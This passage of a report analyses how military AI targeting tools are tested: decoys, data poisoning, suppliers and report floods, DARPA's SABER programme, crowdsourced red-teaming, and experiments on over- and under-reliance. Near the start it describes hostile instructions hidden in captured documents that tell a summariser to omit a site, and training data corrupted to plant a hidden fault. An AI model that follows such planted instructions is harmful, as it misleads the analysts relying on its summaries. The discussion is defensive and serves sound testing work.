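| Entry point | What the enemy gains | Main defences | What the defences cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | Wasted missiles, or launchers that pass for lorries | Different kinds of sensor, repeated looks, decoys in the training and test images | Time, and launchers that only one sensor saw |
| Corrupted training data | A model with a hidden fault | Records of each image's origin, a second labeller, a test set in separate custody | Fewer usable images and slower retraining |
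| Hostile instructions hidden in collected text | A summary that omits or distorts something | No power for the summariser to change records or send orders, original sources beside each summary | Less automation |
| Compromised suppliers | An altered model or component from a trusted source | Lists of components, signed files, inspection before installation | Money and delay |
| Floods of plausible false reports | Analysts who run out of time or believe a false picture | Counting each origin once, limits on any one source's share of the queue, random checks | Slower reaction to a genuine surge |

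Corrupted training data is difficult to detect with an accuracy test. If the fault affects only vehicles with a rare marking, and no vehicle in the test set has that marking, the fault won't lower the score. Testers have to look into where the data came from, and an outside team can't do that unless the programme kept records.

Hostile text exploits the fact that language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as the same kind of input. A captured document might contain an instruction to leave a certain site out of the summary. Filters catch some of these instructions, but a programme shouldn't count on them to catch every one. It is safer to restrict what the software can do, in case it follows one. A summariser that can only write a draft can still mislead an analyst by omitting the site, but it can't delete the site from the database.

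An enemy can also combine attacks, for instance by sending a flood of false reports on the night it moves its real launchers. The manual tells testers to assess what happens when someone exploits several weaknesses at once. Testers who try each defence separately could miss that all of them need an hour from the same two analysts.

### A decoy campaign as a test record

In a hypothetical trial, a range contains 40 real launchers and ordinary traffic. Analysts have six hours to review the tool's flags, which they take in random order. On the second day, the red team adds 60 decoys.

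| Measure | Ordinary day | Decoy day |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers flagged | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Ordinary vehicles flagged | 12 | 12 |
| Decoys flagged | – | 48 of 60 |
| Model's recall | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Model's precision | 75 percent | 37.5 percent |
| Review time per flag | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Flags reviewed | 48 of 48 | 48 of 96 |
| Real launchers reviewed | 36 | 18 |
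| Real launchers confirmed | 34 | 16 |
| False targets confirmed | 1 | 7 |

The model's recall is the same on both days, yet the headquarters confirms 16 launchers instead of 34 because the decoys lengthen the queue and slow the review. At the old pace of five minutes per flag, the analysts would have reviewed 72 of the 96 flags and reached 27 real launchers, so the longer queue alone leaves nine unreviewed. Good decoys also take longer to examine, and the slower pace leaves nine more unreviewed. The seven false targets would then use up missiles.

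The engineers respond by requiring a second sensor to agree before a flag enters the queue. Against the same decoys, this rule removes 32 of the 48 decoy flags, but also the flags on four real launchers. That leaves 60 flags, and at six minutes each the analysts have just enough time to review them all, including 32 real launchers. The programme still needs the red team to retest with decoys that the developers haven't seen, because these usually fool the second sensor too. In that retest, the rule again removes the flags on four real launchers, but only eight of the 48 decoy flags. The queue now holds 84 flags, review time goes back to 7.5 minutes per flag, and the analysts reach about 18 real launchers, the same as without the rule.

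A real trial would need several staffs and a random order of days, since analysts who have met decoys once will be suspicious the next day. It would also need to separate the effect of the decoys from that of other pressures. Finding out whether operators catch seeded errors would take a separate kind of test.

### DARPA's SABER

SABER is the most ambitious public attempt to do this in the field, although it tests vehicles and drones rather than headquarters tools. Blue teams bring existing AI systems, a red team selects and combines attacks, and a government team develops further attacks and helps carry them out. The red team has some knowledge of its targets because the blue teams start sharing details of their vehicles when the programme begins, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers to bidders.

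The plan covers 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself across difficult terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the other, the team tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

Bastian's formula for the red team's effectiveness is *R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*). *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. *R* rises as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. Time and cost belong in the formula because an enemy will prefer a cheap attack that he can repeat. But *R* can also mislead, because it can rise when the attack does no more harm than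 before. With equal weights and all three measures at 0.8, *R* is 1.25. If the team only gets faster and cheaper, so that *T* and *C* fall to 0.6, *R* rises to 1.5, which is the 20 percent improvement set as the target for the third experiment. Testers should therefore publish *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

A headquarters could adapt *P* by using the number of confirmed launchers instead of speed. In the decoy trial, *P* would then be 16 / 34, or 0.47. If *P* were based on the model's recall instead, it would be 1, and the attack would appear to have failed.

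No SABER results appear to be public yet, and the programme is fairly young. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, with field tests still to come. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's official page, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". DARPA has reason to stress the gap that its programme will fill, but Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the Army's cyber commander, similarly described the work of learning to defend the Army's own AI as "very nascent", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

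### Crowdsourced red-teaming

The Pentagon's AI office has tried a different method, letting many people look for faults. In a pilot it announced in January 2025, over 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional patients to test how three language models summarised clinical notes and answered requests for medical advice. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. Participants reported over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* records that an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty.

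The 800 findings amount to only about four per participant. The office didn't publish how many were serious, how many were duplicates or how many attempts it took to find them, and it withheld the names of the models. Readers therefore can't tell from the count which model is safer, or whether any of them is safe enough. Most enemies also have a narrower goal and more patience than the participants, who were users looking for mistakes.

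The method could still suit a headquarters tool. Fifty targeting officers would know which small errors in a summary matter, and some would try questions that a security specialist wouldn't think of. Secrecy would limit the crowd to people with clearances. The AI office promised a playbook so that other parts of the department could run such exercises, but no published version seems to exist.

Most of the programmes with public details are American. Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with its defence science laboratory among the partners, but that doesn't show how British forces attack their own headquarters tools in tests. NATO has its own version of Maven, and American findings would apply to it only as far as the two versions share models, data and suppliers.

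### What the 2026 manual requires

The cyber test manual took effect on 25 February 2026 and applies to all the department's systems, including prototypes and in-service systems that change. Testers must be independent of the developers and plan for the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. They may not skip a component because they already know it will fail. Programmes must give all current results to the official who grants authority to operate, verify fixes, and reassess the risk when new software is released or adversaries adopt new tactics.

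These are good rules, but little in them is specific to AI. In a table of things an attacker might exploit, the AI entry lists corrupted training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and attempts to copy the model for testers to "consider". It doesn't mention decoys, hostile text or floods of false reports. The manual covers attacks through cyberspace, which excludes physical decoys such as a canvas launcher. SABER does study such deception, but in ground vehicles and drones. A programme could therefore follow the manual and never test its launcher finder against decoys, unless someone wrote them into the operational test plan.

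The manual is also departmental policy, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for setting up that board, approved the manual about six weeks after the AI strategy listed testing among the "blockers". His approval may not reflect a change of view, since the draft had been waiting for his signature since at least July 2025 (CSIAC, 2025).

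### What a clean result leaves open

If a red team makes 20 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. The team couldn't sample at random from everything an enemy might do, because nobody has a list of the possibilities.

A red team may also find nothing because it was weak or short of time. Organisers can check this by planting weaknesses beforehand. If they plant ten and the team finds six, the team has probably missed a good share of the real ones too, especially if those are subtler. A report that omits the team's hours, access and list of attempts is hard to interpret, whatever the result.

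Red-team results also go out of date quickly. Axios reports that Army Cyber Command plans to pilot new AI tools in cycles of perhaps 30 to 90 days, while a single SABER exercise takes nine months. A red team could therefore deliver its report on a version that is no longer in use. A programme that updates monthly needs a stored set of attacks to run against each release, and human attackers to test the larger changes.

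### Independent teams or developers?

The case for having developers attack their own tool is strong. They already know how it works, can inspect the model's internals, and can often fix a fault within days of finding it. An outside team that can only use the tool's interface may spend most of its time learning things the developers could have told it.

But developers share the assumptions that went into the design. If they never thought of canvas launchers when they built the tool, they may not think of them when they attack it. A bad result also delays their own product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to go beyond vendor-led evaluation and to stress-test models before deployment.

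A red team can be independent and still have full access. Contracts could make this possible, since the manual says they can give government testers entry to the contractor's laboratories and, where applicable, the source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software. Vendors may resist because the model is their main asset, and the government has to negotiate these rights before it signs.

A drawback of full access is that the team may find attacks no real enemy could carry out. These attacks still matter, because an enemy might steal the model, but how feasible an attack is should affect what gets fixed first. A sensible programme would have developers attack each version as they build it and an independent team with full access attack it before fielding. A few people would then try to hide a vehicle from the tool using only what a launcher crew has, such as paint.

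## Whether military users trust the tools too much or too little

A tool that passes every test described so far can still cause harm if its user misjudges when to trust it. Crews have made fatal mistakes both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting correct advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Automated tracking and identification systems failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

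Legal and ethical writers on AI targeting mostly worry that people will accept wrong advice. The law scholar Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often repeat this worry without evidence. Three studies now provide some evidence, and at face value they suggest that soldiers trust software less than these writers fear. But one quotable figure for this scepticism is almost certainly a counting error, and none of the experiments comes close to reproducing the conditions of a night shift in a wartime headquarters.

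### How much trust a tool deserves

Counting how often people accept advice doesn't show whether they trust it too much. Suppose an analyst decides whether vehicles are launchers or lorries and is right 77 percent of the time. A tool doing the same job is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the analyst wrong in 20.7 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.23), while the analyst is right and the tool wrong in 7.7 percent (0.77 × 0.1). The tool is therefore right about 73 percent of the time when they disagree, and an analyst who always sticks to her own answer shows algorithm aversion.

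If the tool is right only half the time overall, it is right in just 23 percent of its disagreements with the user, and the user's best policy is always to ignore it. So an experimenter needs to know how accurate the user and the tool each are, and then look at what the user does when they disagree. If the tool agrees with the user's first answer and the user keeps it, the experimenter learns nothing about the user's trust.

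### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples represent only city dwellers. Participants used the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

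In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore in their final answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

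People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the software, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction to AI could be worse than none, because it might make a wary user overconfident.

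But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. The top of its scale also doesn't represent experts. Experience and familiarity made up 80 percent of the background index, and people could score points on them by using a translation app or hearing about AI from friends. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the software in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

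These percentages are lower than they should be, because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The analysis covers the five easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, and software gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. For 236 cadets that makes about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9), and Kahn and colleagues scored 516. For the public the same sum gives 1,560, and they scored 1,592. The advice was wrong in about half of these trials, so the numbers can be reconstructed roughly as follows:

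| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Scored trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all scored trials | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Trials with right advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
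| As a share of trials with right advice | 89 percent | 90 percent |

Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, and its results agree with the estimates in the fifth row. In the model, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets still did better, but both groups followed wrong advice about twice as often as the main figures suggest.

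The choice of denominator would matter even more with a better tool. If a tool gave wrong advice in 10 percent of cases and cadets still followed 8.3 percent of that advice, the share of all trials in which they followed wrong advice would fall to 0.8 percent. A vendor could present that as a tenfold improvement on the modelled rate, although the cadets would be as likely as before to accept a wrong answer.

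### Were the cadets wiser or just paying attention?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better at handling advice, though they say they can't prove it. Their model gives this limited support. Being a cadet predicted fewer mistakes, but background in AI, attitudes to AI and scores in the practice rounds did not. They seem to have tested only for a straight-line effect of AI background, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

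The comparison group is a bigger problem. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 percent, when guessing would have scored about 50. Some of the public may not have understood the task, and others may have been clicking through it. Someone who answers both questions at random will get the first one right half the time, and will then switch to the wrong answer in half of those cases. In trials with wrong advice, this person will appear to follow it 25 percent of the time without having read it.

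If two in five members of the public clicked at random and the rest behaved exactly like the cadets, the group would follow wrong advice about 15 percent of the time. That would account for most of the gap between the cadets' rate and the 18 percent observed among the public. Random clicking would also explain why the matched public responded so little to differences between advisers. They changed their answer in 12.1 percent of trials with software and 11.1 percent with a human analyst, and describing the adviser as well tested made almost no difference. It would help to know how often people change their answers without advice, but the participants who received no advice couldn't revise theirs.

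The comparison is also difficult because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become commonplace. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI hasn't changed enough to matter, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that even a little background changes how much people rely on software. The comparison group also consists of young people with some university education, who have probably taken up chatbots faster than most.

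The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when they were told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when they were told it was still being tested. (These rates are useful only for comparing the two conditions, because the paper gives the cadets' overall rate as 6.5 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.) Whether the adviser was a human or software made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take these results as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Switching more often for the better-tested adviser would be sensible if the descriptions were true, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A single sentence about testing, which the cadets couldn't check, nearly doubled how often they switched. Officers told that the launcher finder "passed its tests" are in much the same position, and they may not know whether the Barrier Removal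 Board waived half of those tests.

Asking soldiers how much they trust AI is less informative than watching how they use it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, whereas more of the public agreed, by about 27 points. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher on the overall trust index (0.61 against 0.59), and attitudes to AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the experiment. Brookings describes research on the technical, operational and oversight conditions under which American troops are willing to work with AI. This research is useful to tool designers, but soldiers who say they would check a tool's output may not do so.

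### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials among cadets and 45.1 percent among the public. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If so, armed forces should worry more about officers ignoring good tools than trusting bad ones.

The counts don't support this. The paper describes the analysis as limited to trials where the software contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 is close to the number of all easier trials with software advice. If about 258 of these had correct advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" are 89 percent of them. For every one to be a real rejection, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong at least 89 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. In practice, they were right 77 percent of the time.

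Most of the 229 are almost certainly trials in which a cadet gave the right answer, got the same answer from the software and kept it. If the cadets were as accurate as in the practice rounds, their answer matched the software's in about 199 of the 258 trials. In the other 59, the cadets kept their wrong answer about 30 times, or roughly half. This estimate is rough because the exact split between right and wrong advice is uncertain. If the number of trials with correct advice were ten higher or lower, the share of disagreements in which cadets rejected the advice could range from 37 to 67 percent.

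The cadets may well have rejected a lot of good advice, but neither the published 44 percent nor its similarity to the public's 45 percent shows that they did. The problem doesn't affect the results on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues have the first answers, so they could easily fix it by reporting the disagreements separately. They do acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it and not because they distrust the software.

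### Refusing strikes that software proposes

The Israeli evidence comes from people and decisions closer to war. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

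The design compares reactions to the same kind of advice from two sources. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The team had treated the outcome as an open question. According to the University of Haifa's web page for the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, officers might defer to software because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of worries about AI's limits and who would answer for its errors. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the difference.

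Approving fewer strikes isn't in itself better judgement. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistakes, and they approve ten fewer when they think that software proposed them:

| Who supposedly proposed the strikes | Sound strikes approved, of 80 | Mistaken strikes approved, of 20 | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Software, if the officers look harder for mistakes | 72 | 2 | 74 |
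| Software, if they are only more reluctant | 62 | 12 | 74 |

The officers in the second row rejected ten mistaken strikes, while those in the third rejected only sound ones, also ten. Both groups have the same approval rate, and the published summaries don't include the correct decision for each strike, which would be needed to distinguish them.

The officers in the third row trust software less than they trust people but still approve 12 of its 20 mistakes, so lower approval of software doesn't rule out automation bias. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias "in this context". That is a fair answer to the claim that people defer to machines more than to other people, but they may still rely on both more than their accuracy warrants.

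Experience in a field can also make people too sceptical. Logg and colleagues (2019, abstract quoted in Jason Collins, *Algorithm aversion*) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Forecasting is very different from targeting, but the finding is a good reason not to treat an officer's reluctance as proof of expertise.

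The second main finding of *Black Box Warfare* is that explanations made people more willing to accept the software's proposals. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion, while Shereshevsky says more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. A commenter on Schneier's blog says the second experiment was the one with explanatory data, given as three points of source data. If so, and if the finding comes from comparing the two experiments, any other difference between them could have contributed. A smaller gap is also not necessarily an improvement, since an explanation that makes a mistaken strike more convincing would shrink it too.

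The same reader reports that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. This is second-hand, but it suggests that approval depends partly on how much someone wants to strike, whatever they think of the tool. Another reader wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Reports about AI targeting in Gaza, some of which the project page cites, may also have made participants more careful if they had read them. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

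### Why accounts from war sound different

One Israeli intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Israeli military disputes this account, and the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* states its position. American critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

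The accounts and the experiments can both be accurate. The +972 investigation of Lavender drew on six officers, who were not a random sample of those reviewing targets. Whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a recommendation also depends on the evidence. Participants in the aircraft experiment had at most ten seconds for their first answer, and the cadets still resisted most of the wrong advice. But they had the picture and a guide in front of them, so they could quickly compare details such as the shape of a wing tip. An officer can't find out in 20 seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group when the evidence is a list of his telephone contacts.

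Probably the most important difference between the aircraft experiment and the war is whether people can check the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues calculated their rates of automation bias, 8 and 18 percent, only from the easier rounds, because the harder ones completely hid a feature and participants couldn't confirm the right answer. That was reasonable for scoring, but it excluded the half of the experiment that most resembles intelligence work. An officer who reads a language model's summary of 40 intercepted calls has no picture to compare it with. The rates are therefore better evidence about an analyst checking a yellow box around a vehicle than about that officer.

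The order of events also differs. In the aircraft experiment, people committed to an answer before they received any advice, and they saw that answer on the screen again when they made their final choice. This probably made them less likely to switch, because many people don't like to contradict themselves. In a headquarters, the box is usually on the image before the analyst looks at it, so she may never form an opinion of her own. The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors, such as overlooking a launcher because it has no box, since participants had to identify every aircraft.

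Nothing serious depended on the answers, either. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned 0.1 percent of their course points for finishing it, apparently regardless of how accurately they identified the aircraft. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. People may be careless about approving an imaginary strike because it kills nobody. But refusing one has no consequences either, whereas an officer who refuses a real strike may have to justify it to a superior, and the launcher left intact may fire that night. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related fear, that soldiers will take less care to prevent failures if they can blame the software for them. Imaginary strikes can't test this because they have no real consequences for which anyone could be blamed.

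The participants also had little time to develop habits. Each one in the aircraft experiment made ten scored decisions, and the advice was wrong in about half the cases, so the adviser never built up a good record. An analyst near the end of a twelve-hour shift may have seen the tool identify 50 vehicles in a row correctly, and tiredness and shorter deadlines can also change how much she relies on it. The participants also differed from working analysts. The West Point cadets were 22 or 23 on average and had yet to serve as officers. The Israeli participants were military personnel, many of whom may never have reviewed a target. For British and Chinese forces, the only evidence in these three studies comes from surveys of the general public.

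An officer who approves almost everything may be following orders rather than trusting the tool too much. The NZ Herald describes Lavender as giving each person a percentage score for how likely he is to belong to a militant group. Somebody has to decide which score is high enough. Kahn and colleagues, citing *The Washington Post*, think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that Israel accepted more casualties for each mid-ranking target than American military tradition allows, which is a question of policy as much as of technology.

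The earlier calibration example shows how much a confidence threshold can affect the number of mistaken targets. Of 200 objects that the tool labelled launchers with about 90 percent confidence, 120 were launchers, and of 200 at about 60 percent, 90 were. If a commander allows strikes only on the first group, 80 of the 200 targets are mistakes. If he lowers the threshold to include the second group, 190 of the 400 are. The number of mistaken targets more than doubles because the commander changed his order, although the model and everyone's trust in it stayed the same. Psychological tests of the operators would therefore not detect the change.

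Officers who distrust a tool can also end up approving more strikes with it, because it finds so many more targets. Shereshevsky presents this part of his argument as theory, without experimental support. In his example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the targets found by people but, because they distrust software, only half of those it finds, they would still go from approving 90 strikes a year to approving more than 9,000.

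## How time pressure, workload and reliability change reliance

More proposals also mean less time to check each one. In experiments, short deadlines often make decisions worse, but only some studies find that they make people agree with software more often, and the evidence on whether they make people accept more wrong advice is mixed. These findings only partly support critics of AI targeting, who fear that officers in a hurry will accept whatever the software proposes.

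### Why people check less

An analyst can accept a yellow box with one click, but to check it she has to open the source image, zoom in and perhaps look at a second sensor. Suppose she has ten minutes for 20 boxes, two of which are wrong, and a proper check takes a minute. She can check ten boxes, which on average will include one of the wrong ones. With five minutes, she can check five and will probably miss both. A heavier workload has the same effect. If radio calls take up five of her ten minutes, she again has time for only five checks.

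An operator learns how often checking finds an error. If the tool is right 80 percent of the time, one check in five finds one. If it is right 99 percent of the time, only one in a hundred does, and after a week of finding nothing she will probably use her time for something else. This isn't necessarily automation bias, because if the outputs she has no time to check are right 90 percent of the time, accepting them all is better than rejecting them all. Accepting unchecked outputs becomes a problem when the harm from a single error far outweighs the time saved, or when the tool has become less accurate and she hasn't noticed.

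Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured this kind of checking directly in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw each image briefly before it turned grey, then had to uncover it with a small window they moved with the mouse. Some had ten seconds per bag and others five. In half the trials, participants first saw the verdict of an automated aid that was right 85 percent of the time.

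People could stop searching a bag once they found a weapon, but when there was none they had to decide when they had looked enough, and they uncovered 20 percentage points more of the image on average. The short deadline cut this extra searching from 22.7 points to 16.8, and the automated aid cut it from 22.0 to 18.0, so both made people stop looking earlier. If haste made people rely more on the aid, the aid should have cut the extra searching more under the short deadline, but there was no sign that it did.

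### Fewer errors, but a larger share uncaught

If people check a reliable tool less, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes. The invented figures below show what this could mean for 1,000 boxes.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong boxes | Share the analyst catches | Errors that get through | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 200 | 70 percent | 60 | 30 percent |
| 95 percent | 50 | 40 percent | 30 | 60 percent |
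| 99 percent | 10 | 10 percent | 9 | 90 percent |

The most accurate tool is the best for the commander, even though the analyst using it misses nine errors out of ten. But a more accurate tool can let more errors through if the analyst catches a smaller share of them. If a tool's accuracy rose from 80 to 90 percent and the share of errors the analyst caught fell from 70 to 30 percent, 70 errors per 1,000 outputs would get through instead of 60.

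*Automated decision aids* (2023) offers some experimental support for the assumption behind the table. In its air-traffic task, people had to spot aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid was wrong, they made more errors than people without an aid. An aid that was right only 75 percent of the time influenced their choices less than a more reliable one. People who gave the right answer despite wrong advice took longer than they did without an aid. If resisting bad advice takes extra time, a short deadline should make it harder.

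Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied imperfect advice in a task closer to headquarters work, a simulated command-and-control exercise. Eighteen people decided which targets to engage, with help from aids of higher or lower reliability. When the more reliable aid was wrong, accuracy suffered more if the aid had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, both kinds of help reduced accuracy. This is a reason to run separate tests on a tool that recommends a missile and one that only shows the launcher on a map, even if both are equally accurate.

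The table assumes that the analyst never rejects a correct box. Suppose she uses the 95 percent tool and wrongly rejects 4 percent of its 950 correct boxes. Those 38 errors, plus the 30 she let through, make 68, more than the 50 the tool would have made without her. This happens in experiments too. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were right 85 or 96 percent of the time improved people's performance, but they also cite recent studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best possible result. More checking therefore helps only if the person can tell a wrong box from a right one.

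### Three claims about haste

Three claims about haste are separate, though writers on military AI often treat them as one: that it worsens decisions, that it increases agreement with the software, and that it increases agreement with wrong advice. Another invented example shows how some of these can be true while others are false. An officer reviews 100 boxes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

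| What happens | Right boxes accepted, of 90 | Wrong boxes accepted, of 10 | Times she agrees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has plenty of time | 80 | 4 | 84 | 86 |
| Haste makes her reject more good boxes | 72 | 4 | 76 | 78 |
| Haste makes her accept more good boxes | 88 | 4 | 92 | 94 |
| Haste makes her accept more wrong boxes | 80 | 8 | 88 | 82 |

Her decisions get worse in the second row, although she agrees with the tool less, and improve in the third, where she agrees with it more. Only the fourth row shows the danger that concerns critics of AI targeting. An experiment can detect it only by giving people wrong advice and counting those cases separately.

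### Worse decisions

The best-supported finding is that time pressure makes decisions worse. In the baggage experiment with the movable window, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent with ten seconds to 83.7 percent with five. The share of weapons missed rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.0 points. Some of the extra misses may be late answers, because the experimenters told participants that running out of time counted as "no weapon", but late answers can't explain the extra false alarms.

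The aid didn't make people more accurate: they were right 86.3 percent of the time with it and 88.3 percent without it, mainly because it often flagged harmless bags and they believed some of these flags. Based on the published averages, their error rate on harmless bags rose from about 13 to 17 percent with the aid. Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that people relied on the aid more when they had less time. They note that earlier experiments with much tighter deadlines did find this, and that relying more on an aid can improve results if it is better than the person.

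Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two baggage-screening experiments with deadlines of 4.5 and 9 seconds. In one, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the bag, and the shorter deadline hurt performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter deadline hurt only participants working without the aid. Even so, in most conditions person and aid together did worse than the aid alone.

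This matters for a headquarters, where analysts usually see the tool's box before judging the image themselves. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) proposed a similar hypothesis, that haste would increase over-reliance when advice comes first but not necessarily when it follows the person's own answer. Hiding the box until the analyst has looked would take extra time, and she would have to search the thousands of images that the tool is meant to search for her.

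### More agreement

The study most often relevant to strike planning is *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), from MIT. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, assigned Tomahawk missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a plan. In one scenario they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to re-plan.

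The odds of calling on the software were about twice as high in the rushed scenario (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance didn't differ significantly, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The deadline alone probably did not cause the extra calls. The new orders also gave participants a second plan to make, which gave them more reason to ask for help regardless of how much time they had. Boussemart and colleagues checked that behaviour was similar in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios, which shows that the tasks started out about equally hard. To isolate the effect of the deadline, they would have needed a third scenario with the same change of orders but plenty of time to respond.

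Using the software also doesn't necessarily mean accepting its plan. The best performer in the rushed scenario let the software draft a plan, then reassigned a pair of missiles. Others refused to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Several said afterwards that they should have used it after the new orders, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Haste can evidently make some people neglect a useful tool. The study could not show whether haste also makes people accept an unusable plan, because the software's plans always met the hard limits on navigation equipment and warheads.

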